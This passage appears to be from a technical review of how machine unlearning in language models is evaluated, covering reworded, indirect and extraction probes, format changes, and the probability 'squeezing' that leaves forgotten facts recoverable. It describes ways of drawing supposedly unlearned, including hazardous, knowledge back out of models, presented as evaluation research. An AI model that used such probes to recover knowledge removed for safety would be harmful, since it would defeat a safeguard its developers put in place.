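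If a model has a 5% chance of guessing an answer correctly and makes 15 independent guesses per question, it will appear to remember more than half of the facts even if it has never seen them. Real guesses are not independent, though. A model that makes the same guess every time stays at 5%, and most models will fall somewhere in between. The effect is worst for yes-or-no questions, of which TOFU has many, because a model that answers at random will almost certainly be right at least once in 15 tries. Singh and colleagues therefore built their own dataset from dates, names and places.

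The cleanest remedy is to test a retain-only model on the same wordings and report both rates. If there is no such model, the original model still offers a partial comparison. When Singh and colleagues scored each fact by the worst result across many wordings instead of by a single question, the share of facts revealed rose by up to 43 percentage points for unlearned models and by 31 points for the original model. Using more wordings draws more facts out of any model, so worst-case rates are not comparable between test sets with different numbers of wordings.

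The same caution applies to RMU's result on the Challenger facts. If the guesses were independent, a 10% chance of guessing right on each of the 15 indirect wordings would be enough to raise that result from 4% to 80%. An answer like "73 seconds" is much harder to guess than that, so the model more likely still knows the facts, but SUITE has no retain-only model to confirm this.

### Generating probes from a knowledge graph

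Writing and checking facts by hand limits a probe set to a few topics. Several groups have automated this work with a knowledge graph, which stores each fact as two entities and the relation between them, such as (Harry Potter, attends, Hogwarts). *GONE* (2026) takes such facts from the public databases Wikidata and ConceptNet and turns them into single-fact questions, paraphrases, and questions that take several steps to answer.

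A graph can also come from the forget set itself. Jiang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) did this in *Holistic Audit Dataset Generation for LLM Unlearning via Knowledge Graph Traversal* for MUSE, a benchmark in which models forget news articles or Harry Potter books. MUSE had only 100 test questions. A program extracted the facts from the forget and retain texts and deleted those that appeared in both, because the model is supposed to keep them. A language model, given the original passage, then wrote roughly four questions for each remaining fact. This produced 69,609 questions about the news articles and 111,855 about the books.

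Unlearning looked much less effective on the larger set. Gradient ascent with a term to protect retained knowledge cut the number of answers the model still knew from 19 to 3 on MUSE's own news questions, but only from 23,605 to 21,650 on the generated questions, or from 34% to 31%. Jiang and colleagues stress that they found over a thousand times as many remembered answers as MUSE did, but they also asked about 700 times as many questions, so the percentages are more informative. They did not include a retain-only model for comparison, so some of the 31% may be answers that a model could work out from the question.

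Removing the shared facts cut the number of news questions by 45%, but it cut the number of apparent failures to forget by 58% to 73%, depending on the scoring. Many of those failures involved facts that the model did not need to forget.

Automation introduces errors. When Jiang and colleagues checked a sample by hand, only 76% of the facts extracted from the news and 61% of those from the books were accurate. The questions were more reliable, with recorded answers that agreed with the source text in 91% of cases for the news and 84% for the books. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026), which also generates its questions with language models, warns of shortcuts that let a model answer without the intended reasoning. Peleg and colleagues add that when a graph built by a model is used to choose which facts to forget, some of those facts can end up in the retain set. Trying each probe on the original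 model first is a safeguard here too, and *Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models* does this for a set of 342 probes.

### Test sentences that the model learned indirectly

All of these probes need a list of facts, and some forget sets are hard to break down into facts. A novel, for example, also teaches a model about style, characters and the kinds of things that happen in its world. *The Erasure Illusion* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2025) looks for sentences that are not in the forget set but to which a model assigns higher probability after training on it. It uses these sentences to check whether the usual measures of forgetting are reliable.

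They start by fine-tuning a copy of the original model on the forget set. A program then generates sentences and rephrases them repeatedly, favouring words that the fine-tuned copy finds likely. It also pushes each sentence away from the forget set in embedding space, where a sentence's position is the average of the model's internal activations as it reads. A sentence stays in the test set if it passes three checks:

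- Fine-tuning on the forget set made it more likely, by more than it did for the bottom quarter of the forget set's own sentences.
- Its distance from its 100 nearest neighbours in the forget set is at least 1.5 times the usual distance within that set.
- It reads about as fluently as the forget set.

Jia and colleagues applied this to a fantasy novel, a set of toxic comments and texts on biological weapons. They unlearned each from three models, using NPO and RMU separately, which gave 18 unlearned models, and computed seven common measures of forgetting. Some are based on how likely the text is under the model, others on tests of whether the text was in the training data, and one on the model's hidden layers. In 61.1% of the 126 comparisons, the average for the new sentences differed from the average for the forget set by more than half a standard deviation. In most of these cases the new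 sentences appeared less forgotten, but in nine they appeared more forgotten.

The novel accounts for much of this, with 38 of its 42 comparisons over the limit, compared with 17 for the toxic comments and 22 for the weapons texts. This may be because a novel's influence is harder to capture in its exact sentences, but the experiment doesn't test that explanation.

An earlier trial in the same study used real fan fiction instead of generated sentences. After a model had unlearned the novel, the fan fiction furthest from the novel in embedding space tended to look the least forgotten. But the model had also trained on the fan fiction, which the unlearning did not target, so it is not surprising that the model still retained those stories. Generated sentences avoid this problem, but a sentence can become more likely because it resembles the novel's style, even if it describes none of the novel's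 events.

The generated set is also deliberately difficult. When Jia and colleagues relaxed the required distance to what is usual within the forget set, the differences shrank, in some cases almost to zero. A hundred such sentences are enough to show that a measure can indicate success too early, but not how often this would happen on ordinary text.

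## Whether rewording the question or changing its format brings the fact back

A user who gets no answer to a question can reword it, use another name for the subject, or turn it into a quiz item. Two groups warned in 2024 that such small changes could defeat unlearning. Thaker, Hu and colleagues tested models that had unlearned TOFU's invented authors or Harry Potter, in *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks Are Weak Measures of Progress*. According to Singh and colleagues, rewording a question or altering one option in a multiple-choice item was enough to produce correct answers. Lynch, Guo and colleagues proposed stricter tests in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*. Later studies measured how much of the unlearned knowledge comes back, and their results range from almost none to nearly all of it.

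### Rewording the question

Singh and colleagues used three small language models to reword each test question, making 15 versions of every question in their own dataset, Less Prominent Facts (LPF), and nine of every question in RWKU. LPF has 100 questions whose answers the model should forget, about five historical events such as the Challenger disaster and the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa. They asked the model being tested each version twice, once alone and once after three questions and answers it was meant to retain, an idea they took from the two 2024 papers. They count a fact as forgotten only if the model fails on every attempt.

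On the RWKU benchmark, Phi-3 Mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, was trained to unlearn ten famous people at once. One of the methods was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer refusing over giving its old answer. The table gives the share of facts that each model revealed.

| Model | Question, one wording | Question, worst case | Fill-in-the-blank, one wording | Fill-in-the-blank, worst case |
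|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 61% | 79% | 58% | 91% |
| Gradient ascent | 41% | 69% | 44% | 73% |
| GradDiff | 0% | 22% | 5% | 22% |
| DPO | 28% | 42% | 32% | 48% |
| NPO | 24% | 50% | 34% | 55% |

The gradient ascent run used a low learning rate because at a higher one the model lost nearly all the knowledge it should have kept.

All the scores rose, even those of the original model, which had unlearned nothing, so part of the increase comes from having more attempts. Dividing each score by the original model's score on the same test removes much of that effect. The NPO model revealed 40% as many facts as the original model with one wording of a plain question, and 64% as many in the worst case. The ratio rose from 66% to 87% for gradient ascent and from zero to 28% for GradDiff, but only from 46% to 53% for DPO.

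On the fill-in-the-blank items, by contrast, only GradDiff showed a clear increase in the ratio, from 8% to 25%. The ratio went from 58% to 61% for NPO and from 75% to 81% for gradient ascent, and it fell slightly for DPO. For these three methods, rewording an item drew out more facts mainly because it does so for any model.

Singh and colleagues point out that RWKU's own harder questions, some of them multiple choice, reveal less than their worst-case test. But the benchmark averages over these questions, so repeated attempts don't inflate the scores. The original model answered 61% of the plain questions correctly and 64% of the harder ones. After unlearning with gradient ascent, accuracy was 41% on plain questions and 54% on harder ones. It rose from 24% to 35% with NPO and from zero to 13% with GradDiff, but barely changed with DPO, at 28% and 30%. The gap of 11 to 14 percentage points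 for three of the four methods is probably a fairer estimate of the effect of changing the question than the worst-case increases, although multiple choice leaves room for guessing.

Which facts leaked after GradDiff also varied erratically with the prompt. The model recovered 11.5% of the facts when asked the reworded questions alone, 12.4% when the same questions followed retained ones, and 22.1% in at least one of the two formats. It recovered hardly any facts in both, whereas the original model recovered 72% in both. This could happen if the answers had become unlikely but still ranked close enough to the top for a small change in the prompt to bring them out, though scattered lucky guesses would produce much the same pattern.

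On LPF, RMU had the largest increase from a single question to the worst case. Its increase was about 12 points larger than the original model's, and rewording could explain that difference.

### Aliases, reversed relations and one-step inferences

Wang and colleagues built a benchmark, UGBench, to test 13 methods across the full unlearning scope. These include gradient ascent, NPO and a refusal method, each alone and with two kinds of retain loss. Another method only adds a prompt instruction telling the model to act as if it had never known the subject. The test questions for TOFU and Harry Potter are reworded versions of the originals. Those for a third dataset, ZsRE, use aliases, reverse relations or require one-step inferences.

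In one of their examples, a model was trained to forget that the invented author Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti writes French literature. It answered the trained question about his genre by saying that he wrote travelogues, but when asked which genre of literature he was best recognized for, it answered French literature.

On average, though, rewording the question made the recorded answer less likely. Wang and colleagues measured the answer's probability, adjusted for length, in a model that had unlearned 5% of TOFU. After gradient ascent, it was 83% on the trained questions and 60% on the reworded ones. After NPO, it was 84% and 61%. The prompt-based method, which leaves the parameters unchanged, also scored lower on reworded questions, at 64% compared with 90%. This is probably because a model fine-tuned on TOFU has learned one wording of each question especially well.

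These models had forgotten very little in the first place, so rewording had little to bring back. A model never trained on the authors gave the recorded answers a probability of 15% on the original questions and 12% on the reworded ones. After each of the 13 methods, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 still scored at least 87% by ROUGE on the trained Harry Potter questions. When Wang and colleagues unlearned only 1% of TOFU, the models forgot more, and the forgetting carried over much better to reworded questions. On those questions, the probability was 29% after gradient ascent and 31% after NPO, compared with 69% for the prompt-based method and 15% for the retain-only model.

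They also measured the probability of a paraphrased answer for six unlearning methods on the same 1% of TOFU. It was between 9% and 17% on the trained questions and only 0.4 to 1.4 percentage points higher on the reworded ones.

ZsRE has 73 alias questions, 96 reversed questions and 259 one-step inferences. On a model with 1.3 billion parameters, ROUGE scores after unlearning were mostly above 80% on all three kinds, compared with about 50% for the retain-only model. The exception was the prompt-based method, which scored 65% on aliases. High scores could mean that the unlearning didn't carry over to these questions, or that the model had forgotten little in the first place, as with Harry Potter.

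A further experiment separates the two explanations by comparing scores on the trained questions with scores on rewordings and one-step inferences. It tested seven existing unlearning methods on an 8-billion-parameter Llama reasoning model trained on outputs of DeepSeek-R1. ROUGE scores were 57% to 63% on the trained questions, 58% to 67% on rewordings, and 72% to 76% on one-step inferences. Rewording raised scores by at most five points, and by about two for most methods. Scores on one-step inferences were 13 to 18 points higher than on the trained questions. With Llama 2, the corresponding gap was as large as 24 points.

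The retain-only version of the smaller model scored about the same on the one-step questions as on the other ZsRE questions, which makes it less likely that the one-step questions were simply easier. A model can apparently fail to name Prince Charles's son when asked and still use the name to find the son's birthday. This agrees with the Challenger results of Peleg and colleagues, where a model unlearned with RMU revealed most of the facts only in answer to indirect questions.

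### Five ways of asking for the same answer

In *Cascade*, Yu, Duan and colleagues (2026) put together a wider set of prompts, sorted into five types, for a model that had unlearned 10% of TOFU.

| Type | What the prompt does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Repeats the trained question | What is the full name of the author born in Taipei on 05/11/1991 who writes about leadership? |
| Paraphrase | Asks for the same fact in other words | Which leadership writer was born in Taipei on November 5th, 1991? |
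| Indirect | Names the person and asks for nothing in particular | Tell me about Hsiao Yun-Hwa. |
| Clue | Offers part of the question as a text to complete | Complete the following fact: What is the full name of the author born in Taipei on 05/11/1991 who ___ |
| Extraction | Tells the model to reproduce or guess the answer | I am testing memorization. Please reproduce the exact answer to this question. |

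Their indirect prompts name the subject, unlike the indirect questions in SUITE. The last three types had three templates each, so the 400 questions produced 4,400 replies per model.

Yu and colleagues count an attack as successful if the reply contains the recorded answer. By this measure, NPO leaked nothing, and their own method, Cascade, leaked in 0.1% of cases on average. But most recorded answers in TOFU are whole sentences, so a model could reveal an author's name or genre in different words without the attack counting as successful.

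They therefore also report the word overlap with the recorded answer, which averaged 0.27 for NPO and 0.04 for Cascade. They take the NPO figure as a sign of partial recovery, which is doubtful because a model that knows nothing about the author could also score 0.27. In their main comparison, a retain-only model that had never seen the answers scored 0.39 on the original questions, because any fluent reply repeats words from the question. The prompts are a useful addition to rewording, but these scores do not show which of the five types is most likely to bring a fact back.

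### Four formats and two patterns of failure

Changing the format can change the form of the answer as well as the question. Ye and colleagues built a benchmark called ORT to measure the effect of such changes, using 200 famous people as targets. It has plain questions, fill-in-the-blank items, multiple-choice items, and questions that require the model to spell out its answer one character at a time. The multiple-choice and fill-in-the-blank items test the same knowledge, as do the spelling and plain questions, so each pair differs only in form.

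Ye and colleagues tested four methods. Refusal training and DPO used question-answer pairs, while gradient ascent and NPO used running prose about each person. They measured how far unlearning lowered the probability of the correct answer, rather than marking replies right or wrong. In each cell of the table below, the first number is the percentage fall for facts the model should forget, and the second is the fall for facts it should keep. A minus sign means the probability rose.

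| Model and method | Plain question | Fill-in-the-blank | Multiple choice | Spelled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, gradient ascent | 42 / 8 | 49 / 21 | 20 / 8 | 15 / 4 |
| Llama 3, NPO | 47 / 6 | 53 / 21 | 20 / 7 | 17 / 5 |
| Llama 3, refusal training | 58 / 48 | 34 / 29 | 6 / 5 | 19 / 14 |
| Llama 3, DPO | 49 / 33 | 27 / 20 | 4 / 1 | 12 / 6 |
| Mistral, gradient ascent | 42 / 16 | 41 / 16 | 3 / 1 | 55 / 42 |
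| Mistral, NPO | 53 / 27 | 55 / 32 | 4 / 1 | 80 / 72 |
| Mistral, refusal training | 33 / 13 | 24 / 35 | 11 / 12 | −3 / −7 |
| Mistral, DPO | 36 / 16 | 38 / 29 | 11 / 11 | 51 / 45 |

Ye and colleagues describe cross-task transfer failure, in which forgetting weakens as the test format becomes less like the training format. In the clearest case, refusal training on Llama 3 cut the probability of the right answer by 58% in plain questions, the format used in training, by 34% in fill-in-the-blank items and by 6% in multiple choice.

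A second failure, called unseen token generalization failure, occurs when the model has to express the fact with tokens that unlearning never suppressed. Gradient ascent and NPO suppress the fact about equally well in plain questions and fill-in-the-blank items, since both call for words that appear in the forget texts. They have less effect when the answer is a letter or a string of single characters. On Llama 3, gradient ascent cut the answer's probability by 49% in fill-in-the-blank items but by only 15% when the model had to spell the answer out.

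After unlearning, a model can still pick the right letter in a multiple-choice question because the forget loss has no term for that letter. Suppose the forget texts mention that Stephen King was born in 1947. Gradient ascent lowers the probability of "1947" after words about King's birth. But a multiple-choice question already lists the year, and if it is option A, the model only has to produce "A". Adding a loss term for "A" would do little good, because the same letter is right in some questions and wrong in others. The model becomes less likely to answer "A" here only if training has weakened whatever lets it match King with 1947.

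Similarly, a model processes "author" as one token and the spelled-out "a-u-t-h-o-r" as six others, with no visible connection between them. If unlearning had weakened the model's knowledge that King is an author, both forms of the answer should have become less likely by about the same amount.

### Forgetting or general damage

On Llama 3, refusal training lowered scores on plain questions by 58% for the people to be forgotten and by 48% for knowledge the model should have kept. Most of the effect therefore comes from the model refusing questions in general. The fall was larger for the targets by about 10 points on plain questions, 5 on fill-in-the-blank items and less than 1 on multiple choice. The drop from 58% to 6% across formats thus reflects how refusals carry over between formats more than how forgetting does.

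Standard ability tests show the same pattern. Ye and colleagues found that refusal training and DPO changed scores little on MMLU and TruthfulQA, which use multiple choice, but clearly lowered them on TriviaQA, where the model answers in its own words. Yu and colleagues also found evidence that refusals can hide an answer without removing it. After they trained a model to refuse questions about the TOFU authors, its replies shared few words with the recorded answers, but it still gave those answers a probability of 0.79, compared with 0.95 before unlearning.

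Gradient ascent and NPO were more selective on Llama 3, but NPO's effect still varied widely by format. Compared with retained facts, scores on the target facts fell by an extra 40 points in plain questions, 32 in fill-in-the-blank items, 13 in multiple choice and 12 when the answer was spelled out.

On Mistral, the spelling results are weak evidence that unlearning removed the target facts. NPO cut the probability of spelled-out target answers by 80%, but it also cut that of retained answers by 72%, so the model had mostly lost the ability to spell out answers. Ye and colleagues draw the same conclusion, which also applies to gradient ascent and DPO on Mistral. In multiple choice, no method on Mistral lowered the target answers by even three points more than the retained ones.

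### Could the model be guessing?

A model that has lost Stephen King's birth year may still pick 1947 from a list. It could pick the right answer by chance, or it could rule out 1839 using retained information that King writes about modern America. Even after the fact is lost, the expected multiple-choice score is therefore above zero, and a percentage drop that treats zero as complete loss understates how much knowledge has gone.

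The size of this effect can be estimated. If $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the probabilities of the right letter before and after unlearning, and $g$ is what a model without the knowledge would reach, then the share of the knowledge lost is

$$\frac{p_0 - p_1}{p_0 - g}$$

On Llama 3, gradient ascent lowered the probability of the correct letter in multiple-choice questions from 0.71 to 0.57. The size of the loss depends on $g$, the probability the model would give the correct letter without knowing the fact. If $g = 0$, the loss is 20%. If all four options are equally plausible, $g = 0.25$ and the loss is 31%, still well below the 49% for fill-in-the-blank items. The two losses would be equal if $g$ were about 0.42, which is quite possible, since a model that can reject two of the four options reaches 0.5. Elimination could therefore explain the whole gap between the two formats here.

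The same explanation is less plausible for gradient ascent on Mistral, where a model without the knowledge would have to pick the right letter 63% of the time, and for refusal training on Llama 3, where the figure is about 60%. As with RWKU, the questions are about famous people, so nobody can measure how often a model that never learned about them would answer correctly. A version of ORT that used TOFU's invented authors could settle this by including a model trained only on the retained data.

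The spelling questions avoid the problem because they offer no options to eliminate. On Llama 3, gradient ascent and NPO lowered scores for spelled-out answers by about a third as much as for ordinary ones, with little damage to retained facts. This is the best evidence in ORT that forgetting is tied to particular tokens, though it comes from one model.

### How the gap depends on the method

ORT does not show whether refusal training transfers poorly because of its objective or its data, since the refusal methods trained on questions and the other two on prose. Singh and colleagues provide part of the missing comparison. On LPF, they trained every method on question-answer pairs, then tested fill-in-the-blank items as well. RMU's model revealed 14% of the facts in the worst case over reworded questions and the same share over fill-in-the-blank items. For NPO, both figures were 1%. Adding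 fill-in-the-blank items and hints to the full worst-case test changed only NPO's score, which rose from 3% to 4%. The effects of methods that do not rely on refusals can therefore carry over from questions to blanks without training on prose.

Refusals can carry over too. A model unlearned with JensUn, which also trains toward a refusal, revealed none of the LPF facts in either format. Standard refusal training did much worse in Singh and colleagues' RWKU test. The model revealed 75% of the facts in response to at least one version of a plain question, compared with 79% before unlearning.

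The amount of training also matters. RMU's 43-point increase on LPF came from a model trained for only five passes through the forget set, so its worst-case score must have been at least 43%. After 60 passes, the worst-case score was 19%.

In *SAUL*, Choi, Yang and Park (2026) show how much the gap can differ between methods on the same questions. They unlearned 1% of TOFU from a one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model and had a GPT model reword each of the 40 questions once, telling it not to copy more than three words in a row. A second language model judged the replies. Before unlearning, the model answered 82.5% of the original questions correctly and 50% of the reworded ones, so here too the rewording itself made the test harder.

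Two methods nevertheless did worse on the reworded questions. After unlearning with PDU, which limits how much retained knowledge the model may lose, the model still gave 8% of the answers when questions used the trained wording and 37% when they were reworded. As a share of the original model's score, that is a rise from 10% to 73%, so a test using only the trained questions would have made PDU look fairly successful. With BLUR, which treats forgetting and retention as two nested problems, the model went from 36% to 49%, almost the original model's score on the reworded questions.

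For the other six methods with results on both sets, the reworded questions recovered between 0.5% and 2.5% of the answers on average. Choi and colleagues had tuned these methods until the replies to the trained questions shared almost no words with the recorded answers. Their ROUGE scores were 0.02 or less, far below the score of about 0.4 for a model with no information about the authors. At least some of the replies were broken. One model gave an author's name as "Basma" followed by "experience" over and over. A model that gives broken replies whenever an author is mentioned will also give them when the question is reworded.

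These six methods also damaged other knowledge. The model answered 81% of the questions about real authors correctly before unlearning, and between 35% and 71% afterwards. On questions about the other invented authors, whom it should still have known, its score fell from 90% to between 50% and 68%. SAUL, which stops optimizing the forget loss once it reaches a set level, scored highest on both sets of questions after unlearning.

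## Why training against a text mostly suppresses its wording

One of TOFU's invented authors, Hsiao Yun-Hwa, writes in English to reach a global audience. After a one-billion-parameter Llama model had unlearned 20 authors with NPO, including Hsiao, the probability of the recorded answer about her language fell from 0.98 to 0.06. The model instead replied, "She mainly writes in English," which shares few words with the recorded answer. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, use this example to show that a model can retain a fact after unlearning the sentence that stated it. This happens partly because the probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to one, so whatever unlearning takes from the recorded wording has to go to other words, which may express the same fact.

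### One step of gradient ascent

A language model first gives every possible next token $i$ a raw score $z_i$, called a logit. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Gradient ascent lowers $\log p_t$, where $t$ is the token in the forget text. The derivative of $\log p_t$ is $1-p_t$ with respect to the target's own logit and $-p_i$ with respect to any other logit. A step of size $s$ therefore makes these changes:

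$$\Delta z_t = -s\,(1-p_t), \qquad \Delta z_i = +s\,p_i \quad (i \neq t)$$

Every other token's logit goes up, in proportion to the probability the token already has, so the likeliest alternatives gain most.

Suppose the target wording has a probability of 0.70, a synonym has 0.20, and everything else, treated as a single token, has 0.10. A step with $s=1$ lowers the target's logit by 0.30 and raises the other two by 0.20 and 0.10. The new probabilities are about 0.59, 0.28 and 0.13. Repeating the step gives the rest of the table.

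| Steps | Target wording | Synonym | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.24 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.89 | 0.10 |

The last column rises at first and then falls, because the synonym gains probability so quickly that it takes some from the other words as well. Ren and Sutherland (2024) named this the squeezing effect in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, where they used it to explain why too much training with DPO makes even the preferred answers less likely. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) shows that in a simplified model, the most likely alternative always becomes more probable after a step of gradient ascent. This happens because, as in the table, that token's logit rises more than any other token's.

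*Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (Zhai, Shao et al., 2026) reaches a similar result with a simpler assumption, that the alternatives keep their ratio to one another. If the target's probability falls to 0.01, the synonym gets two thirds of the remaining 0.99, or 0.66. Under the exact gradient, it gets even more. Either way, the model gives the synonym about as confidently as it once gave the target, or more so.

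None of this shows that the most likely alternative is a synonym. If the next most likely answer after "English" were "French", the same steps would produce a confident wrong answer, and that reply would no longer contain the fact. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, makes the stronger claim that some of the displaced probability will move to equivalent content. Softmax guarantees that the probability moves to other tokens, but where it goes depends on which tokens were already likely.

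### What the arithmetic leaves out

Training changes a model's parameters, not its logits one at a time, and the same parameters produce the logits for every token after every prompt. In most language models, the last operation computes each logit as $z_i = u_i \cdot h$, where $h$ is the model's internal vector at that position and $u_i$ is a vector belonging to token $i$. If a step moves only $h$, the logits change by

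$$\Delta z_i = -s\,u_i\cdot\Big(u_t - \sum_j p_j u_j\Big)$$

When the token vectors have length one and are perpendicular to each other, this reduces to the earlier formula. But words with similar meanings often have similar vectors. If $c$ is the cosine similarity between the target and the synonym, and the other token vectors are perpendicular to both, the synonym's logit changes by $-s(0.30c - 0.20)$ in the example above. The logit still rises if $c$ is below two thirds, but falls along with the target's if $c$ is higher. Shared parameters can therefore weaken or even reverse the squeeze.

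They are also the only reason that forgetting generalizes at all. For a small step on an input $x$, the effect on another input $x'$ is roughly

$$\Delta z(x') \approx -\eta\,K(x',x)\,G(x)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $G(x)$ is the push derived above, $1-p_t$ for the target and $-p_i$ for the others. The matrix $K(x',x)$ measures how much the two inputs' logits depend on the same parameters in the same way. Li and colleagues take this decomposition from Ren and Sutherland. If $x'$ is a rewording that the model processes much like the trained question, $K$ is large and the answer becomes less likely for the rewording too. If $K$ is zero, the rewording is unaffected. The formula does not predict the size of $K$ for a given pair of questions.

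The same reasoning applies within an answer. Gradient ascent on the recorded sentence about Hsiao lowers the probability of "English" after the words that precede it in that sentence, but the loss has no term for "English" after "She mainly writes in". If the model starts its reply with "She", the fact is suppressed only as far as the effect carries over from the recorded wording to the new one. The letter of a multiple-choice option is a more extreme case, as Ye and colleagues showed.

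### What happens to paraphrases during training

The first sign that the loss on the forget texts is a poor guide came from a small model that Yao and colleagues trained against harmful replies. After about 200 batches, the loss on those replies had passed 60, yet the model still answered harmful prompts with harmful text. It stopped only once further training had reduced its replies to blank space. The wording of the training replies can therefore become extremely unlikely well before a model stops producing the kind of content they express. This doesn't show that the model was paraphrasing, because harmful replies are a broad category and not a single fact.

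Li and colleagues conjecture that squeezing lets facts survive unlearning, and they tested this on 10% of TOFU. They sampled varied replies from the original model, sorted them by probability into the top 20%, the next 40% and the bottom 40%, and had a judge model score how close each reply was in meaning to the recorded answer. The likeliest replies were the closest, as the conjecture requires. They then tracked each group's probability during unlearning. As the recorded answers became less likely, the likeliest alternatives at first became more likely under both gradient ascent and NPO. Their probability stayed high under NPO, but under gradient ascent it later collapsed along with that of everything else.

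After unlearning with NPO, the model's own replies were almost as close in meaning to the recorded answers as the top group had been, and considerably closer than a retain-only model's replies. The comparison with the retain-only model is needed because a reply can resemble the recorded answer just by following the question. For example, Li and colleagues count it as a leak when the model connects an author's interest in sustainability with Taipei, but the question had already named Taipei as his childhood home. In a more convincing case, the model was asked for a book with the same theme as "The Town That Drowned" and named "The Village That Vanished", the title in the recorded answer, which it could hardly have produced from the question alone.

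The rise in the probability of close paraphrases has been measured, at least for one benchmark, but it is still a conjecture that this rise is why the facts leak. If a paraphrase was already the second most likely reply, the model would produce it once the recorded wording had gone, even if the paraphrase's own probability had not changed. The probabilities that Wang and colleagues report for paraphrased answers don't settle this, because they report none for the model before unlearning or for a retain-only model. It is therefore unclear whether the paraphrases had become more or less likely.

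### Penalizing the model's own alternatives

If training against a text moves probability to other replies the model was already likely to give, a developer can train against those replies too. Li and colleagues propose two ways to do this, which they call bootstrapping because the extra targets come from the model.

BS-T works on tokens. Gradient ascent puts all its weight on the recorded token, but BS-T moves a share $\lambda$ of that weight to the model's current top $k$ tokens, divided in proportion to their probabilities. If $M$ is the total probability of those $k$ tokens, an alternative among them now changes by

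$$\Delta z_i = s\,p_i\left(1-\frac{\lambda}{M}\right)$$

The theorem in the paper's main text has the sign of the added term reversed, but the proof gives it correctly. With $\lambda = 0.2$ and $k = 10$, the values that Li and colleagues chose for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, $M$ is usually close to one, so each likely alternative still gets about 80% of its upward push. By this arithmetic alone, BS-T would only slow the squeeze. In their measurements, however, the likely alternatives became steadily less likely throughout training, so the shared parameters presumably cause much of the decline.

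BS-S samples several whole replies that the model is confident in and adds them to the forget set. Once the model begins to reply "She mainly writes in English", that sentence joins the forget set too, and the loss gains a term for "English" after "She mainly writes in".

The gains depend on how much the model must forget. Li and colleagues combine forgetting and preserved usefulness into one score, where higher is better. When the eight-billion-parameter model had to forget 5% of TOFU, BS-S scored 0.60, BS-T 0.58 and NPO 0.53, compared with 0.62 for the retain-only model. At 10%, all three were within 0.02 of the retain-only model's 0.65. At 1%, BS-S was again the best unlearning method, but it scored 0.49 against the retain-only model's 0.62.

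These tests used the trained questions, so they show that BS-S suppresses more wordings of the answer, but they don't show what happens when the question changes. In another test, the model unlearned BBC news articles and then answered questions about them. BS-S and NPO scored almost the same for remembered knowledge, 0.325 and 0.329. Both scores were already close to the retain-only model's 0.317, so there was little room for improvement.

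Both methods also have drawbacks. When asked about Hsiao's language, the BS-T model answered fluently but incorrectly that she writes in a Taiwanese dialect. The BS-S model avoided the word "English" but produced a partly garbled sentence. BS-S also needs extra memory for every sampled reply, and both methods are sensitive to $\lambda$.

Zhai and colleagues' method pulls the logits of the leading candidate tokens toward one common value, rather than pushing down a recorded token and some of its alternatives. A synonym among those candidates then gains no advantage over the others when the recorded token loses its lead.

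### Why NPO and refusal training fail differently

For a given answer, NPO pushes the logits in the same direction as gradient ascent, but its weight shrinks as the answer becomes less likely. In the three-word example, gradient ascent would keep pushing after the target had almost vanished and drive nearly all the probability onto a single token. Something like this may explain the collapse that Li and colleagues saw, in which a model unlearned with gradient ascent answered every question by repeating "always". NPO slows down earlier, when the paraphrases have gained probability and the model still writes fluently.

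NPO also applies a single weight to the whole answer. Suppose the first five words of a recorded answer each become a thousand times less likely, while the word that carries the fact keeps its original probability. With $\beta = 0.1$, the weight drops to about 0.06, so NPO pushes that word down about 6% as hard as gradient ascent would. A model can therefore satisfy much of the NPO objective by beginning its sentence differently. This follows from the formula, but it is a guess that this effect preserved "English" in Hsiao's case.

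Refusal training moves the logits in the opposite direction. It raises the logit of the refusal's first word and lowers every other word's logit in proportion to that word's probability, so the most likely wordings lose the most. A synonym may briefly gain probability while the main wording falls faster, but every version of the answer must become less likely as the refusal's probability approaches one. Refusal training therefore doesn't lastingly shift probability toward paraphrases on the trained question.

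Refusal training leaves the rest of the answer alone because its loss doesn't include the words that would follow if the model did start to answer. On TOFU's length-adjusted scale, a twenty-token answer still has a probability of 0.76 when its first token has fallen to 0.01 and the other nineteen stay at 0.95. This could be why Yu and colleagues found that a refusal-trained model still gave the recorded answers a probability of 0.79.

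The model must also learn when to refuse, and the forget set doesn't determine which feature of the questions should trigger a refusal. The model could respond to the person's name or to the short, direct form of the question. Ye and colleagues believe that refusal methods tie the new behaviour to the question's format. Their results on Llama 3 fit this explanation, because refusals depended more on the format of the question than on the person it was about. However, they did not vary the format while keeping everything else fixed, so the explanation remains an inference from the pattern of failures.

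### Evidence from inside the unlearned models

If unlearning mainly changes which words come out, the fact should still be present earlier in the computation. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and researchers can read a provisional next-token distribution from each one. Wang and colleagues did this for two models unlearned with gradient ascent, one on Harry Potter and one on TOFU, and tracked the rank of the first important word of the correct answer. The word's rank rose sharply in the middle layers and was still high in the final ones. They conclude that unlearned models keep target facts in their middle layers, and that this is one cause of poor generalization.

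The measured ranks are weak support for that conclusion. The models in Wang and colleagues' main tests had barely forgotten the trained questions, so we would expect the answer to appear in the middle layers. A stronger test would compare the layers of a model that reliably fails to give the answer with those of a retain-only model. Wang and colleagues also show the analysis only for gradient ascent.

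A broader study, *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025), examines the prompt instead of the layers. Zhang, Qian and colleagues, who are not the group that developed NPO, removed one token of a question at a time and measured how much less likely the model's answer became. The key tokens are those whose removal lowered that likelihood the most. The researchers compared the key tokens before and after unlearning for six methods and three models, and recorded how often the two sets were similar. The table gives averages over the six methods.

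| Material | Key tokens similar, answer still correct | Key tokens similar, answer forgotten |
|---|---|---|
| BBC news | 69.6% | 35.4% |
| Harry Potter books | 49.6% | 28.2% |
| Hazardous biology | 24.3% | 18.0% |

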